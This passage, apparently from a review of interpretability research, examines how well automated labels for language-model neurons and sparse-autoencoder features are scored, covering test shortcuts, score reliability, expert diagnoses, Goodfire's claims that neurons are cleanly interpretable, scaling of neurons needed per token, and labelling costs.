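It is less clear whether the scorers on Neuronpedia used the shortcuts. In the 16 cases per scorer where the middle-token rule gave the wrong answer, the language models were mostly right. They accepted 9 or 10 of the 11 activating excerpts that had no mark in the middle, and rejected all 5 non-activating excerpts that had one. But they also tended to score higher on features for which counting marks worked well, and Chen leaves open whether they used that cue. The available evidence shows that a score of 84% on these tests is a poor measure of the labels' quality, but it doesn't show that the labels are bad.

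### How much a score depends on the set-up

If a score measures a property of a feature, it should stay about the same when researchers repeat the test. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) tested this with SAEs for Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers changed one part of the procedure at a time: the body of text, the random sample of activating examples given to the explainer, the explainer, and the wording of the label.

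They measured consistency with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

An ICC of 1 means each feature gets the same score every time. Values below 0.5 usually count as poor and those above 0.75 as good. The table gives the figure for Pythia first, then Apertus.

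| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body of text | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Draw of examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Detection was the most stable test overall, and fuzzing was unreliable throughout. Fuzzing scores changed a lot even when the researchers reworded a label without changing its meaning. The most worrying result came from changing the draw of examples, because a feature's score shouldn't depend on which of its firings the explainer was shown. The ten features with the highest detection scores on one draw overlapped with the top ten on another about as much as two random sets of ten would. With 250 features, that is an average of 0.4 features in common.

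Averaging detection scores over several draws would make them more reliable. The standard formula for the reliability of an average of k scores is k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC). Reaching a reliability of 0.75 would take about 14 draws per feature on Pythia and 40 on Apertus. For simulation, where the ICC is around zero, no practical number of draws would be enough.

Some of the instability may reflect real differences between datasets. A feature that responds to programming code could need a different label and score on Wikipedia. But scores also disagreed between two general collections of web text, where this explanation is much less plausible. A low ICC can also mean that the features are about equally good, so there are few stable differences to detect.

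Average scores were much steadier. Pythia's mean detection score was between 0.655 and 0.688 on all four bodies of text. Comparisons between SAE designs are still risky, because the design never accounted for more than 11% of the variance in scores. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest that researchers repeat their tests on new draws and report the ICC before claiming that one design is better than another. Their study tests whether scores are consistent, not whether they are right, and it covers one layer in each model and uses a single scorer.

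### Asking people about the features

A coherent feature might get a low score because its label is poor. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) avoided this problem by leaving out the label. They showed a judge five excerpts, four that activate the feature and one that doesn't, and asked for the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

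The two researchers acted as the human judges for 56 features from SmolLM2, a model with 135 million parameters, and were right 65% of the time. They were right 78% of the time on the strongest tenth of activations. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores ranked the features similarly (rank correlation 0.85) but were usually lower than the human judges' scores, so it doesn't seem to have relied on patterns that people can't see.

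This is good evidence that many features are coherent to a person. It doesn't show that the model learned them, because a feature that fires on one word would pass the test even if it came from a random network. The odd-one-out excerpt also came from text that activates other features, so it was often about something quite different.

In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked experts to judge the labels as well. Three interpretability researchers each spent about two hours examining features from a 16,384-feature SAE trained on layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B. For each feature, they could see 20 activating excerpts, labels from three explainers, and three scores for each label. Each expert gave a final diagnosis for around 90 features, and a classifier extended those judgements to the rest.

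| Diagnosis | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | 51% | 46% | 45% |
| Noisy, with no coherent pattern | 43% | 45% | 46% |
| Label misses a pattern in wording or context | 5% | 9% | 9% |
| Two features split a concept arbitrarily | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

Tests of a single label cannot detect the rarest problem. One feature fired on words that begin with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own feature. The labels were accurate, and an expert could see the fault only by comparing the two features.

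If these figures are about right, they matter a great deal for OpenAI's forecast, because better explainers could fix only the 5% to 9% of labels that miss a pattern. Such explainers could not help with the 43% to 46% of features that have no pattern to describe. But the experts judged features only by the text that activates them, and a more capable explainer might find patterns the experts missed. One expert at first dismissed the label "missing", then noticed that the excerpts expressed the idea in phrases like "citation omitted".

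The percentages are also rough. To check them, one of the authors, with help from Claude Opus 4.8, separately diagnosed the 233 features that at least one expert had fully examined. Kim and colleagues compared the results using macro-F1, which combines precision and recall, gives each diagnosis equal weight, and equals 1 for a perfect match. Each expert's judgements, supplemented by the classifier's guesses, scored between 0.37 and 0.41. Pooling the three experts' judgements raised the score to 0.62, mostly because human judgements replaced the classifier's guesses. A purely automatic method, which relied mainly on the label scores, reached 0.36.

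The automatic method made a more dangerous kind of mistake by classing 58% of the noisy features as well explained. It identified only 10% of them correctly, while the experts identified 67% to 87%. Its cutoff for a good label was low, and a stricter one might have caught more of the noisy features. Still, anyone who trusted the scores would have accepted labels for many features that were just noise, according to the reference diagnosis.

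### Which conclusions hold up

Labels carry real information about when units fire. Chen built cleaner tests by cutting 64-token excerpts at random positions, which removes the middle-token shortcut. On these, a commercial decision model called Jev predicted activations with a correlation of 0.331 when it had the right labels and 0.013 when Chen shuffled the labels among the features. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.194 with the right labels and 0.019 with shuffled ones. Many of GPT-4's explanations of OpenAI's neurons are poor, but they still carry some information, since shuffling them lowered Jev's score from 0.197 to 0.017.

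Flawed scores can also be useful for comparing features, since a shortcut that adds the same amount to every score doesn't change the ranking. Jev's scores were higher on Neuronpedia's excerpts than on the clean ones for 44 of 49 features, but the two sets ranked the features similarly (rank correlation 0.73). Chen kept the labels fixed, which probably explains why this ranking was steadier than those of van der Ben and colleagues, whose new draws could produce new labels.

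The finding that features are easier to label than neurons is fairly reliable. Paulo and colleagues used the same pipeline for both and found a larger gap in Llama 3.1 8B than changes in the set-up are likely to produce. But the random-network results weaken the usual interpretation, because some of the advantage may come from an SAE's ability to pick out patterns in the text, whether or not the model learned to use them.

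Small differences in score are harder to interpret. The apparent plateau in explainer quality could mean that the best explainers write equally good labels or that the test isn't sensitive enough to distinguish them, so it is weaker evidence than it looked. A high score for a single label is also weaker evidence than it looked, and a safety researcher would usually want to rely on single labels.

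Researchers can make the tests harder by drawing the non-activating excerpts from similar features. Chen shows mathematically that choosing the marks in non-activating excerpts the same way as in activating ones would remove the marking shortcuts, but nobody has built that version yet. Bricken and colleagues proposed a still harder test, which runs the model on activations predicted from the labels. Paulo and Belrose report that they have tried this, with "mostly negative results".

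## New evidence that neurons themselves can be explained

After 2023, most interpretability researchers turned from neurons to the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Several groups have since returned to neurons with better explainers and newer subject models. One group includes the researcher who started OpenAI's project. If these groups are right, many of the low scores in 2023 were due to the tools and to GPT-2 XL, and explaining every neuron is a more realistic goal than it seemed.

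### Transluce's labels for a newer model

In October 2024 Transluce, a non-profit research lab, released labels for all 458,752 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) followed the outline of OpenAI's method but trained their own explainer and simulator.

Neurons in Llama and many other recent models work differently from GPT-2's. Each one multiplies two readings of the token's vector x:

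a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

Here g and u are learned weights, and SiLU(t) = t / (1 + e^(−t)), which is close to t when t is large and close to zero when t is very negative. The first factor therefore acts as a gate on the second. If g · x is 4 and u · x is 2, the activation is 3.93 × 2 ≈ 7.9, and if u · x is −2, it is −7.9. If g · x is −4, the gate is nearly closed, and the same two values of u · x give activations of only about ±0.14.

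The neuron then adds a · v to the token's vector, so a strong negative activation has the opposite effect from a strong positive one. Researchers therefore explain each sign, or pole, separately. One Llama neuron had its strongest positive activations on phrases like "east coast" and its strongest negative ones on mentions of places in the Pacific Northwest.

To train the explainer, Choi and colleagues had GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap model, write 50 candidate labels for each pole of 2,000 random neurons. A simulator scored the candidates, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o mini to write labels like the highest-scoring ones. The tuned model then wrote 25 candidates for every pole in the network, and the researchers kept the best one for each.

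Choosing among candidate explanations can matter a lot. One neuron fired on "OBTAIN", "NOTABUG" and the Italian "stabilito". An explanation about stability and reliability scored 0.08, one about the capital letters A and B scored 0.28, and one that listed "word fragments 'ab', 'stab', 'LAB'" and similar fragments scored 0.86.

For comparison, a human expert labelled 100 random neurons, writing about three drafts for each and checking them against the simulator. On new text, the automatic labels averaged 0.61 and the expert's averaged 0.55. The tuned simulator might have given the automatic labels an advantage, because it was trained on labels of the same kind. Choi and colleagues therefore repeated the test with an ordinary Llama 3.1 70B, prompted as OpenAI had prompted GPT-4, and the averages fell to 0.38 and 0.34. A score of 0.38 means the label accounts for about 14% of the variance.

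These scores are well above OpenAI's average of about 0.15, but they came from easier text. Each score used 20 of the neuron's strongest excerpts and 5 random ones, while OpenAI's top-and-random scoring used 5 of each. The prompt explains only part of the improvement. When Choi and colleagues used OpenAI's format, which puts a number after every token, scores fell but stayed above OpenAI's average. Across layers, their average score declined until layer 11 of 32 and then rose, so later layers aren't always the hardest to label.

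In 2023 people wrote better explanations than GPT-4 did. A small model has since done slightly better than a person, largely because it could write many explanations and keep the best one. This supports OpenAI's expectation that automatic explanations would improve, but it is weaker evidence on whether a more intelligent explainer helps. Sampling more explanations also has diminishing returns, since the average score of the best one followed a curve that levels off as their number grows.

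The labels cover only strong activations, but Choi and colleagues found that some behaviours depended on weaker ones. They also found "bible" neurons that activated on text unrelated to the Bible.

### Small circuits made of neurons

A neuron with a good label could still be a poor unit for explaining how a model arrives at its output. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how well neurons work for such explanations by looking for the smallest set of neurons that accounts for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is".

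Let m be the model's score for the right verb minus its score for the wrong one. The researchers keep a chosen set of neurons, the circuit, and set all the others to their average activations. The circuit's faithfulness is

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with no neurons) / (m with the full model − m with no neurons)

where "no neurons" means that every neuron is at its average. If m is 4 for the full model, 0 with no neurons and 3.8 with only the circuit, faithfulness is 0.95. The researchers also do the reverse, setting only the circuit to its averages. If the circuit contains everything that matters, m should then fall to about 0.

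Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse than SAE features for this purpose, partly because they used the MLP layer's output, where each coordinate mixes contributions from all the layer's neurons. When Arora and colleagues used the neurons' own activations instead, the circuits were about 100 times smaller.

The other reason was how researchers chose the neurons. Ablating each one would take too long, so they estimate its effect instead. They multiply the change in the neuron's activation between two contrasting sentences by the gradient, which is how fast m changes with that activation. The usual method averages the gradient over several steps between the two sentences and can be noisy in deep networks. Arora and colleagues used RelP, which treats the nonlinear parts of the network as fixed multipliers and needs only one gradient calculation. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave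 nearly perfect results, and neurons did as well as SAE features.

Arora and colleagues also studied a task that goes from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. Small sets of neurons represented the intermediate steps, such as the state, and changing their activations changed the model's answer. Huang and colleagues had found that intervening on neurons chosen using OpenAI's explanations was mostly no better at changing an answer than intervening on random ones. Arora and colleagues chose neurons by estimated effect instead, and their success suggests that the earlier failure had more to do with the explanations than with using neurons as units. But their circuits don't show that each of the 200 neurons has an accurate short label.

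Some learned features may just be neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examined transcoders, which are dictionaries trained to reproduce an MLP layer's computation rather than its activations. Many transcoder features matched a single neuron in input direction, output direction and firing pattern. The strongest neuron activations explained most of the model's computation and were about as interpretable as the transcoder's features.

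The rest of the transcoder varied from one training run to another, but it represented many interpretable concepts that no single neuron represented, so a complete set of neuron labels might leave those concepts out. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reported that random neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet typically fired in several unrelated contexts when people inspected them. Both findings could be right, because the transcoder study looked at the strongest activations instead of a random sample of neurons.

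### Cammarata's case against superposition

The most ambitious argument that neurons can be explained is an October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Nick Cammarata, who started OpenAI's 2023 project and now works at the start-up Goodfire. He describes the essay as informal and as a working hypothesis. Cammarata once accepted that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons because they have too few neurons to give each concept its own, but he now thinks he and others misread the evidence.

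Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an early image classifier that Cammarata and Chris Olah studied in 2019. They found a car feature that appeared to spread into dog neurons. They interpreted this as superposition, in which the network stored "car" as a combination of dog neurons for later layers to read. Cammarata now reports that nothing in the later layers reads that combination, and he knows of no second published circuit of this kind.

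The most famous polysemantic neuron in the same model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata's new explanation is that the neuron responds to a V shape the two have in common.

Cammarata also retrained the model. In the original, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. With later improvements to the architecture, but the same size and training data, he judged 99% to 100% of them easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, which is a good test because the two explanations predict different things when a network has too few neurons. Superposition should make one neuron respond to unrelated things that seldom appear together, such as vans and collies, while ordinary generalisation should make it respond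 to related things, such as vans and saloon cars. He found that the smaller versions had broader neurons, including one for many kinds of car, but did not mix unrelated things.

For language models, he attributes most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization, in which the range of things a neuron detects grows during training through steps that each make sense. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The first and last look unrelated to someone who sees only the finished neuron.

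This may explain how the neuron came to respond to both, but a useful label still has to mention both. If a neuron has developed through many such steps, its label could be long. Neurons could also have several meanings without superposition. Bricken and colleagues' toy model contained no superposition, but it had a neuron that responded to two contexts because this lowered the training loss.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, reaches a similar view in a different way. She expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons. She argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, that the residual stream needs compression much more, and that the drawbacks of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefits. She also notes that a Goodfire method for splitting MLP layers into components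 yielded fewer active components than neurons.

Other researchers still treat neurons as polysemantic. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, published by Anthropic in August, assume that superposition makes neurons polysemantic. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey from November, gives polysemantic neurons as the reason for working with features.

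The news article on Cammarata's essay summarises some reactions that MIT Technology Review reported. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture of interpretability. Chris Potts of Stanford, a co-author of *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, said the essay amounted to little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems easier. That criticism seems too harsh for the image models, where Cammarata trained new networks to test the idea. It is fairer for language models, because the essay's main figure comes from preliminary audits.

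### What the 90% figure counts

That figure is for Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of its neuron poles have one main job, often with minor related ones. About 7% have two related jobs, and about 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results in models with trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3.

Counting poles can give a different result from counting neurons, because a neuron with one job on each pole may have two unrelated jobs. If 90% of poles have one main job and a neuron's two poles are independent, then both poles have one main job in 81% of neurons (0.9 × 0.9).

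Cammarata says the figure depends on how far an auditor looks into the weak activations, on the layer, and on what counts as one thing. For example, one neuron activates strongly on text about the Titanic and more weakly on text about voyages in general, or steam engines and other technology of the period. An auditor could call this one job with offshoots or several jobs. In the sets he examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures if he considered only strong activations, but these samples were small. He included a number because early readers wanted one, and asks people not to hold it "too tightly".

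His tools could also make a neuron look more polysemantic than it is. The Titanic neuron appeared to have several unrelated functions because the tools analyzed only the text before the current token. In many of those cases, the neuron was detecting that "boat" was about to come next.

Cammarata contrasts his estimate with the 1.7% of neurons that OpenAI's 2023 project found interpretable by its most generous measure, but the two percentages measure different things. The 2023 project counted a neuron if an explanation predicted its activations on individual tokens with a correlation of about 0.7, while the new audit counts a pole if the auditor judges that it has one main job. A pole could easily pass the second test and fail the first, particularly if its weaker activations are hard to predict.

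Even the favorable estimate leaves many poles unexplained. Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model, has 917,504 poles. If 2% to 4% of them went unexplained, as in Qwen3-32B, that would be about 18,000 to 37,000 poles.

### Goodfire's measurements

Goodfire published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to the essay, on November 10, 2026, with Cammarata as a co-author. The paper studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. In this model, a shared expert also processes every token.

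Tigges and colleagues first tested how many neurons the model needs at once. For each token and layer, the chosen experts have 4,096 neurons in total. They kept the 320 strongest activations (7.8%) and set the rest to zero, but did not change the shared expert. The model's loss rose by 2.9%.

The 2.9% figure is small for such a large change. When Cunningham and colleagues put an SAE's reconstruction into one layer of Pythia-70M, the loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, rose by about 15%. Pythia-70M is a tiny model and the SAE was an early one, so the comparison is only rough.

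Tigges and colleagues also report that neurons have most of their influence at the extremes, above the 97th percentile of their activations or below the 3rd. If so, labels based on strong activations cover most of a neuron's influence. But Oikarinen and Weng had found that weaker activations accounted for most of a neuron's effect in an image classifier. The two networks are very different, and the new finding may not hold for every kind of model.

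The researchers then grouped each neuron's strong activations by the circuits involved, meaning which earlier neurons drive that neuron and which later ones use its output. They call each group a mode. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. One neuron that responds to Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

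Grouping by circuit can put two passages on different topics in the same mode, and so count them as one meaning, if the model processes them in the same way. This suits someone who wants to understand the computation, but an auditor may not be able to tell from a short description of the computation which texts make the neuron fire.

To write the labels, AI agents ran experiments on each neuron. This is much closer to what OpenAI hoped for in 2023, when it wanted models to form and test hypotheses, than having GPT-4 read five excerpts. Tigges and colleagues tested the labels in three ways:

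- In detection, a judge model used the label to tell whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- In simulation, a model used the label to predict strong activations token by token. Putting these predictions into the network repaired 73% of the restorable damage from ablating the neuron.
- In input synthesis, a model used the label to write text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

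The synthesis result is perhaps the most impressive, because a label that fit the sample only by chance would be unlikely to lead to a new record. But one kind of text is enough to set a record, so the test doesn't show whether the label covers everything that activates the neuron.

As in Paulo and colleagues' tests, using random text lets overly broad labels score too well on detection. False alarms would also matter more in practice. If 1 passage in 100 activates the neuron, and the judge is right 95% of the time on both activating and non-activating passages, only 16% of the passages it flags would actually activate the neuron.

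The simulation figure is a share of only the damage that could be restored. If ablating a neuron did 10 units of damage and 8 were restorable, repairing 73% of those would restore about 5.8 units, or 58% of the total. Simulation is still a harder test than detection, because the label has to help predict both where the neuron fires and how strongly.

Goodfire sells interpretability to other companies and benefits if people believe that neural networks are easy to understand. In November 2026 The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. These incentives are a reason to want outsiders to repeat the measurements, though they don't make the measurements wrong.

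The choice of text is another reason for caution. In the LessWrong post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises Goodfire's work but points out that interpretability is supposed to help with situations nobody anticipated. testingthewaters asks for tests on gibberish, jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards), odd tokens that make models misbehave, and patterns a model has to learn from the prompt. Labels that work on ordinary text could fail on all of these. OpenAI gave a similar warning about its own explanations in 2023.

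### Why the new scores can't be compared with those from 2023

Goodfire's 95% isn't directly comparable to the average of 0.147 that OpenAI reported for neurons in layer 10 of GPT-2 XL, because the first is an accuracy on whole passages and the second is a correlation across individual tokens. Random guessing would score 50% on Goodfire's measure if half of the passages activated the neuron, and about 0 on OpenAI's.

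A label can pass the detection test and still have a low correlation score. Suppose a neuron fires on exactly one token in a 32-token passage about Colorado. A model given the label "Colorado" correctly predicts that the neuron fires somewhere in the passage, so it passes the detection test. If it then predicts that the neuron fires only on one wrong token, its correlation on that passage is −1/31, or about −0.03.

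The simulation figure of 73% looks more like OpenAI's ablation score, since both compare the effect of simulated activations with the effect of removing the neuron. But OpenAI divided by all the damage from removing the neuron, and replaced the neuron's activation with its average value both on ordinary tokens and on tokens where it was strong. Goodfire's figure covers only strong activations and restorable damage, and both restrictions raise it.

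The subject models differ too. GPT-2's neurons output almost nothing below zero, so OpenAI had no separate poles to explain. GPT-2 XL also has no experts, so every neuron processes every token. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the design of recent models rather than better explanations.

Transluce's result with the untuned simulator comes closest to a common measure, because it uses OpenAI's formula and a similar prompt. Its average score was 0.38, on text that favored the labels. A direct comparison would use Goodfire's agents to explain GPT-2 XL's neurons, then score the explanations on random text with the 2023 formula. If the scores stayed low, the subject models would mainly account for the difference.

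Goodfire's results also conflict with those of Paulo and colleagues, and the conflict is unexplained. In Llama 3.1 8B, the median neuron label in Paulo and colleagues' study scored only 0.53 on detection, barely above chance, even though they counted only the 32 most active neurons on each token and Goodfire considers such strong activations the easy ones to describe. Much of the gap may be because Goodfire's agents could run experiments, while Paulo and colleagues had a model read 40 excerpts once. If so, the gap is good evidence that better explainers help.

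### What neurons add to the output

Shone and Dunlap, two researchers at Anthropic (one in its fellowship programme), took a different approach and looked mainly at what neurons output. Their paper, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), addresses three objections to using neurons to interpret models: that one neuron fires on unrelated inputs, that the representation of a concept changes between layers, and that facts are spread over many neurons.

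To read a neuron's output they used the J-lens, a version of a technique from Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. As Elie, in *J-space, open models*, explains the calculation, researchers nudge the residual stream at one layer and measure how the final layer changes. Averaging over many prompts gives a matrix J for that layer. For a neuron with output direction v, the scores for all the tokens in the vocabulary are then

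scores = W_U · J · v

where W_U is the unembedding matrix. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' VocabProj applies this matrix without J and so ignores what later layers do to the neuron's output. Including J should help most in early layers, where VocabProj did worst.

Their best example is a neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It fires on a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on another about the author of the fourth Gospel. It is polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but in both cases it makes the token "John" more likely, which is a single, coherent function. Transluce's label for this neuron, which describes when it activates, doesn't mention John.

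The neuron also shows why the poles matter. Its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it adds the opposite of its output direction, v. Someone who read the tokens promoted by v would misinterpret the neuron.

In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This doesn't mean that 99% of neurons have one meaning. The John neuron counts as a success even though it fires on both hacking and the Bible. That is reasonable if the goal is to predict what a model is about to say, but anyone using the neuron to find every passage about hacking would also get false positives from the Gospels.

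On the second objection, they moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output kept roughly the same meaning in most layers. Labels for neurons in different layers can therefore use the same terms, which would make it easier to describe how one neuron affects another.

On the third, they found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that most of these neurons represent concepts related to the fact. This supports the reply to Huang and colleagues that many accurately labeled neurons may carry the same information. Shone and Dunlap then try using neurons in safety work in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*.

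### Larger models need more neurons per token

Goodfire's figure of 7.8% comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense models, which have no experts. The study fixed the rise in loss at Goodfire's 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token.

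In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, Google's open family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

| Family | Parameters | Growth in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Growth in neurons needed |
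|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 100× | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 23× | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 7× | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 4× | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

Part of the rise may come from how the group set the limit. Larger models usually have a lower loss, so a 2.9% increase in loss is a smaller absolute amount for them. It is 0.087 for a loss of 3, but only 0.058 for a loss of 2. With a fixed absolute limit, the growth would probably be slower, although a 20-fold increase seems unlikely to disappear.

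These numbers don't necessarily contradict Arora and colleagues' circuit of 200 neurons, because the two studies use different tests. The circuit only has to preserve the choice between two forms of a verb, and the other neurons stay at their averages. inneratom-ai sets the other neurons to zero and requires the model to keep nearly all of its ability to predict text. A small set of neurons may therefore be enough to answer a narrow question about a model, even when a full account of one token would involve hundreds of thousands.

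The group also found that Goodfire's percentage depends on leaving out the shared expert. With the shared expert included, Goodfire's procedure keeps about 18% of the active neurons. If the procedure ranks all of the neurons together, the model needs 12% to stay within the same limit.

The router may also make experts' neurons look more selective than they are. If a router sends an expert only programming text, all of that expert's neurons will activate most strongly on programming text, whatever their weights. In two mixture-of-experts models, the group sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The group has not yet run this check on the model that Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

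Individual neurons could still have good labels. A model could have a million neurons, each with one clear function, and still use 286,000 of them on every token. At one label per second, a person would need more than three days without a break to read the labels for a single token. AI systems can read much faster, but they would also have to work out how the neurons combine.

Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, raised a related objection. Hilton put the share of the best models' internals that anyone understands at under 0.01%, and thought Cammarata's essay gave the public an unrealistic picture, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*. That percentage is hard to check, but it may be consistent with Cammarata's 90%, because knowing a neuron's main function is a small part of knowing how the network uses it.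 Cammarata accepted that some readers had taken the claims too far and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

As of early December 2026, nobody outside Goodfire seems to have published a test of the 90% figure, though inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to do so. To be convincing, the study would need to draw poles at random, include weaker activations, and settle what counts as one job before anyone looks at the neurons. Raters should also judge random directions alongside the neurons without knowing which are which, since people can find a theme in almost any set of excerpts if they can define it loosely enough.

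## How many units have been labelled, and at what cost

Cammarata based his 90% estimate on samples of neurons, but OpenAI planned to label every unit. This is now cheap for small and medium-sized open models. In 2024 Transluce labelled every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for about $21,000, and EleutherAI put the cost of labelling a million features at $200. Testing labels thoroughly costs much more than writing them.

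### The main projects

| Project | Subject model | Units | Labelled | Explainer | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion parameters | 307,200 neurons (48 layers of 6,400) | All | GPT-4 | Not published |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet, size undisclosed | Up to 34 million features | 100 in the main test | Claude 3 Opus | Not published |
| OpenAI, 2024 | GPT-4, size undisclosed | 16 million features | No published count | – | Not published |
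| Paulo and colleagues, 2024 | Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B | Up to 262,000 features per layer | Millions | Mostly Llama 3.1 70B | $200 per million, without testing |
| Choi and colleagues, 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 458,752 neurons (32 layers of 14,336) | All, both poles | Tuned GPT-4o mini | $21,125, or 4.6 cents per neuron |
| Neuronpedia, March 2025 | 11 models | Over 60 million | Over 50 million labels | Various | Not published |
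| Tigges and colleagues, 2026 | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, 35 billion parameters | Neurons, in an online atlas | No headline count | AI agents | No headline figure |

OpenAI gave no price for its 2023 project. EleutherAI estimated in July 2024 that labelling 1.5 million features of GPT-2 with the older methods would cost about $200,000, or 13 cents each. At that rate, labelling the neurons of GPT-2 XL would cost about $41,000, though OpenAI's actual costs may have been quite different.

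The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 contain far more units, but training an SAE produces features without labels. When Templeton and colleagues compared features with neurons, they used labels for only 100 random features. The table's figures of 34 million and 16 million therefore count features whether or not anyone has labelled them.

Neuronpedia is the largest public collection. It began in 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 small, using OpenAI's data and code, and for a time it was a game in which people wrote labels. *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025) reports that players submitted over 10,000 labels, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. The site now relies on automatic labels, which by March 2025 outnumbered the players' labels by about 5,000 to 1.

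In October 2026 Neuronpedia listed 40 models, but it did not fully cover all of them. For Qwen3-32B, it had one dictionary of about 65,000 features from a single layer. A small Google model labelled one of these features ["camouflage, factual, pseudocode examples, fiber bundle"]. This label counts towards the total but would tell an auditor very little. The feature's page draws on 16,384 excerpts of 128 tokens each, or about 2.1 million tokens. A feature that fires on one token in a million would fire about twice in that sample.

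The *Neuron Persona Library* covers every neuron in Qwen3-8B, but it records what happens when each neuron is changed, not what makes it fire. The project pushed each of the model's 442,368 neurons up and then down while asking "Who are you?", and Claude Haiku 5.5 categorised the replies. Of the 884,736 replies, 34,220, or about 4%, described the model as someone or something other than an AI, such as a smallpox virus when one neuron was pushed up. The labels come from a single prompt, so they don't describe what the neurons usually do, and no person has checked them. But the project shows that intervening on every neuron is practical for a model of this size.

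### What drives the cost

Transluce's costs are the most detailed. If researchers write k drafts for each pole of a neuron and score all of them, then

cost = number of poles × k × (cost of writing a draft + cost of scoring it)

Choi and colleagues wrote 25 draft labels for each of 917,504 poles. Each draft cost about 0.07 cents to write and about 0.02 cents to score. Labelling the whole network with one draft per pole would have cost about $850, but the labels would have been worse.

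Most of the cost of writing labels comes from the example excerpts that the explainer reads. For each draft, it read about 2,200 tokens and wrote 26. Showing fewer excerpts, or using a shorter format like the one Lee and colleagues tested, therefore saves far more than asking for shorter labels.

Scoring can cost much more than writing, depending on the test. EleutherAI published these prices per million features in July 2024:

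| Task | Tokens read per feature | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a label | 963 | $160 | $3,400 |
| Detection or fuzzing on five excerpts | 778 | $125 | $2,540 |
| Simulation on five excerpts | 24,075 | $4,700 | $96,000 |

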